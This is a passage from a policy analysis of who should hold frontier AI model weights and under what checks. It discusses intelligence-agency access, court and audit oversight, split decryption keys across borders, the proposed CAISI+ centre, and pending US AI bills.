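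A narrower rule seems workable. Intelligence staff could advise on the building and attack it in drills, but they should have no accounts on the machines that run deposited models and no share of any decryption key. The institute's head should not be on loan from an agency that wants to use the models.

#### Purpose limits and courts

A law or contract can list what a custodian may do with a model and forbid everything else. The wording matters because governments tend to stretch vague permissions. After 2001, American law let investigators demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The NSA used that law to collect records of almost all Americans' phone calls, on the theory that any of them might prove relevant.

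A secret court approved that programme repeatedly from 2006. In 2015 an ordinary federal appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed it. The challengers could bring their case because Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked one of the secret orders in 2013. Courts can strongly limit what a government does, but only if someone outside it knows enough to sue. A custodian should therefore have to tell the developer whenever anyone opens a deposit, and the developer should have the right to go to court.

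The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its confidentiality rules would restrain the AI Office, but the Act would do little to restrain an intelligence service that obtained a model other than through the Office.

Software can enforce some limits better than a statute can. A machine that runs only approved test programs cannot be used to read intercepted messages, even if a minister wants it to be. Someone still has to approve the programs, so the developer and an outside body should both have to sign them.

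#### Outside audit

Auditors could compare the custodian's logs with the tests it had authorised. They would need clearance to see classified work, which rules out most private firms. Britain already has a suitable precedent in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office inspects how the intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers. Parliament could extend that office's duties to a custodian.

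An audit usually comes after the event, which is a serious drawback when model weights can be copied within an hour. The auditor would therefore need to see the logs live and have the power to stop a test.

#### Developer consent

Requiring the developer's consent is the fastest of these checks, because a developer that holds part of the key can refuse immediately. But a developer may be easy to pressure, since it may want a defence contract or fear another letter like the one that shut down Fable and Mythos in June. A developer should also not be able to veto an inspection of its own product. The sensible compromise is for the developer to agree to a list of tests when it deposits the model, and for any other use to need fresh consent.

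These limits are much stronger together than separately, since an official would have to get past the developer, the court and the auditor at once. None of them would stop a government that was willing to break its own laws and had the machines in its own building, and the only reliable protection against that is for the government not to have a copy of the weights.

### Custody across borders

Most countries with a national institute have no frontier developer. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company, Alphabet, is American. A custodian in such a country would mainly hold weights owned by foreign companies, and would need two permissions to obtain them.

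The first is the developer's. A company might deposit a model abroad in exchange for access to a large market, or because a hospital system will not buy a service that a foreign government can switch off. AISI can also offer good testing, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says it has more overall capacity than CAISI. But a developer can get that testing without depositing anything.

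The second permission must come from the home government, and it is harder to get. Sending weights abroad is probably an export, so the Commerce Department could try to stop a deposit with a single letter. It would have an obvious reason to, since a vault in London or Paris would be outside American control and would give spies another target.

Relying on a neutral country may not solve this, because neutrality is easy to fake. For decades more than a hundred governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines. A neutral custodian would therefore need inspectors from every country that relied on it. It might also struggle to reach SL5, because few small countries have security agencies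 strong enough to help.

A foreign institute could hold part of a key instead. Suppose an American developer keeps a sealed deposit at home and splits the key among itself, an American court and AISI, so that any two of the three can open it. The weights would never cross the border. Britain would gain some say over when the deposit opened, but the developer and the court could still open it without Britain. American officials might accept this because they would be giving up very little.

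For most countries, testing and holding keys are therefore much more realistic than running a vault. A country that wants a stronger position could offer secure data centres where foreign developers run their own models, as envisaged in Britain's research programme. The developer would keep control of the weights, and the host country could inspect the building's security.

### A stronger CAISI

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes to expand CAISI into a body called CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, or roughly 7 to 15 times CAISI's present budget.

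The plan comes closer to public custody than most American proposals because CAISI+ would host models' weights for tests that require them. It would hold the weights in an SL5 facility with no connection to outside networks, and run less sensitive tests on computers at the Department of Energy's laboratories. The memo cites an estimate that a test cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. With 80 gigabytes of memory each, 128 chips could hold about 10 trillion weights at one byte per weight. At an assumed $40,000 each, 512 chips would cost about $20 million, a small part of the set-up cost.

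The memo warns that hosting models creates a risk of theft, and that CAISI+ could not host them at an acceptable risk without a secure enough facility. That condition is hard to meet, since the plan aimed for full capacity by early 2027 and the SL5 Task Force does not expect anyone to reach SL5 before 2028. CAISI+ should therefore start with the staff and the evaluations, and leave the weights with their developers until an independent team has tried and failed to break into the facility.

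The plan does less to limit what the government may do with the models. It would make the director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with a place in the daily intelligence briefing and the power to convene emergency meetings of the National Security Council's committees. This would get warnings to the right people quickly, but it would also draw the institute closer to the agencies most likely to want its models. The Federation of American Scientists does propose annual reports to Congress and a review by the Government Accountability Office after three years, but if someone misused a model in the first month, that review would be almost three years away.

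CAISI+ would not automatically gain the power to demand models. The memo recommends that the White House study whether existing laws are enough, and whether Congress should add powers over incident reports, access to models and large computing clusters. If CAISI+ had no right of access, a company could decline to send its most dangerous model to the new building.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. None had become law by 4 December, and any that Congress does not pass by January will need to be reintroduced.

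| Proposal | What distinguishes it | What that could do for weight security |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluations might expose weak security, but a developer would have no federal standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Could stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights, and could make good security a condition of approval |
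| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could see every day how a company guards its weights, if their job included security |

The power to block a release does not by itself protect weights already on a developer's servers. It could make theft more tempting, because a slow approval process would extend the period before release, when stolen weights are worth most. The MONITOR Act should therefore require strong security from the day a developer finishes training, or earlier, instead of checking it just before launch. Requiring approval makes much more sense for open models, because nobody can reverse their release.

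The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would probably do the most for security, since they could notice that a company had stopped following its own rules. But each evaluator would also be another insider, so they would need vetting, and they should be able to inspect the systems that hold the weights without being able to open the files. The draft's liability rule may help less than it seems to, because it covers a model's unintended actions, and a stolen model that attacks a bank is doing what the thief intends. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even a law passed in January 2027 would have little effect before the middle of 2028.

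Developers will object that a regulator could delay American models while foreign rivals catch up. That is a fair objection to slow approval but a weak one to security inspections, which need not delay a launch. The choice of department is a more serious problem. Under these proposals, the commerce secretary who signed the June letter, or his successor, would oversee the new regulator and gain a clearer legal power to block models. Congress could reduce the danger by giving the regulator's head a fixed term, requiring published reasons for each decision and letting developers appeal quickly to a court.

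Some change may come without Congress. According to The Straits Times, the president's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If this includes the theft of weights, it could cover thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, which California's law does not. But a requirement that rests on an announcement is easier to ignore than a statute, and easier for the next administration to drop.
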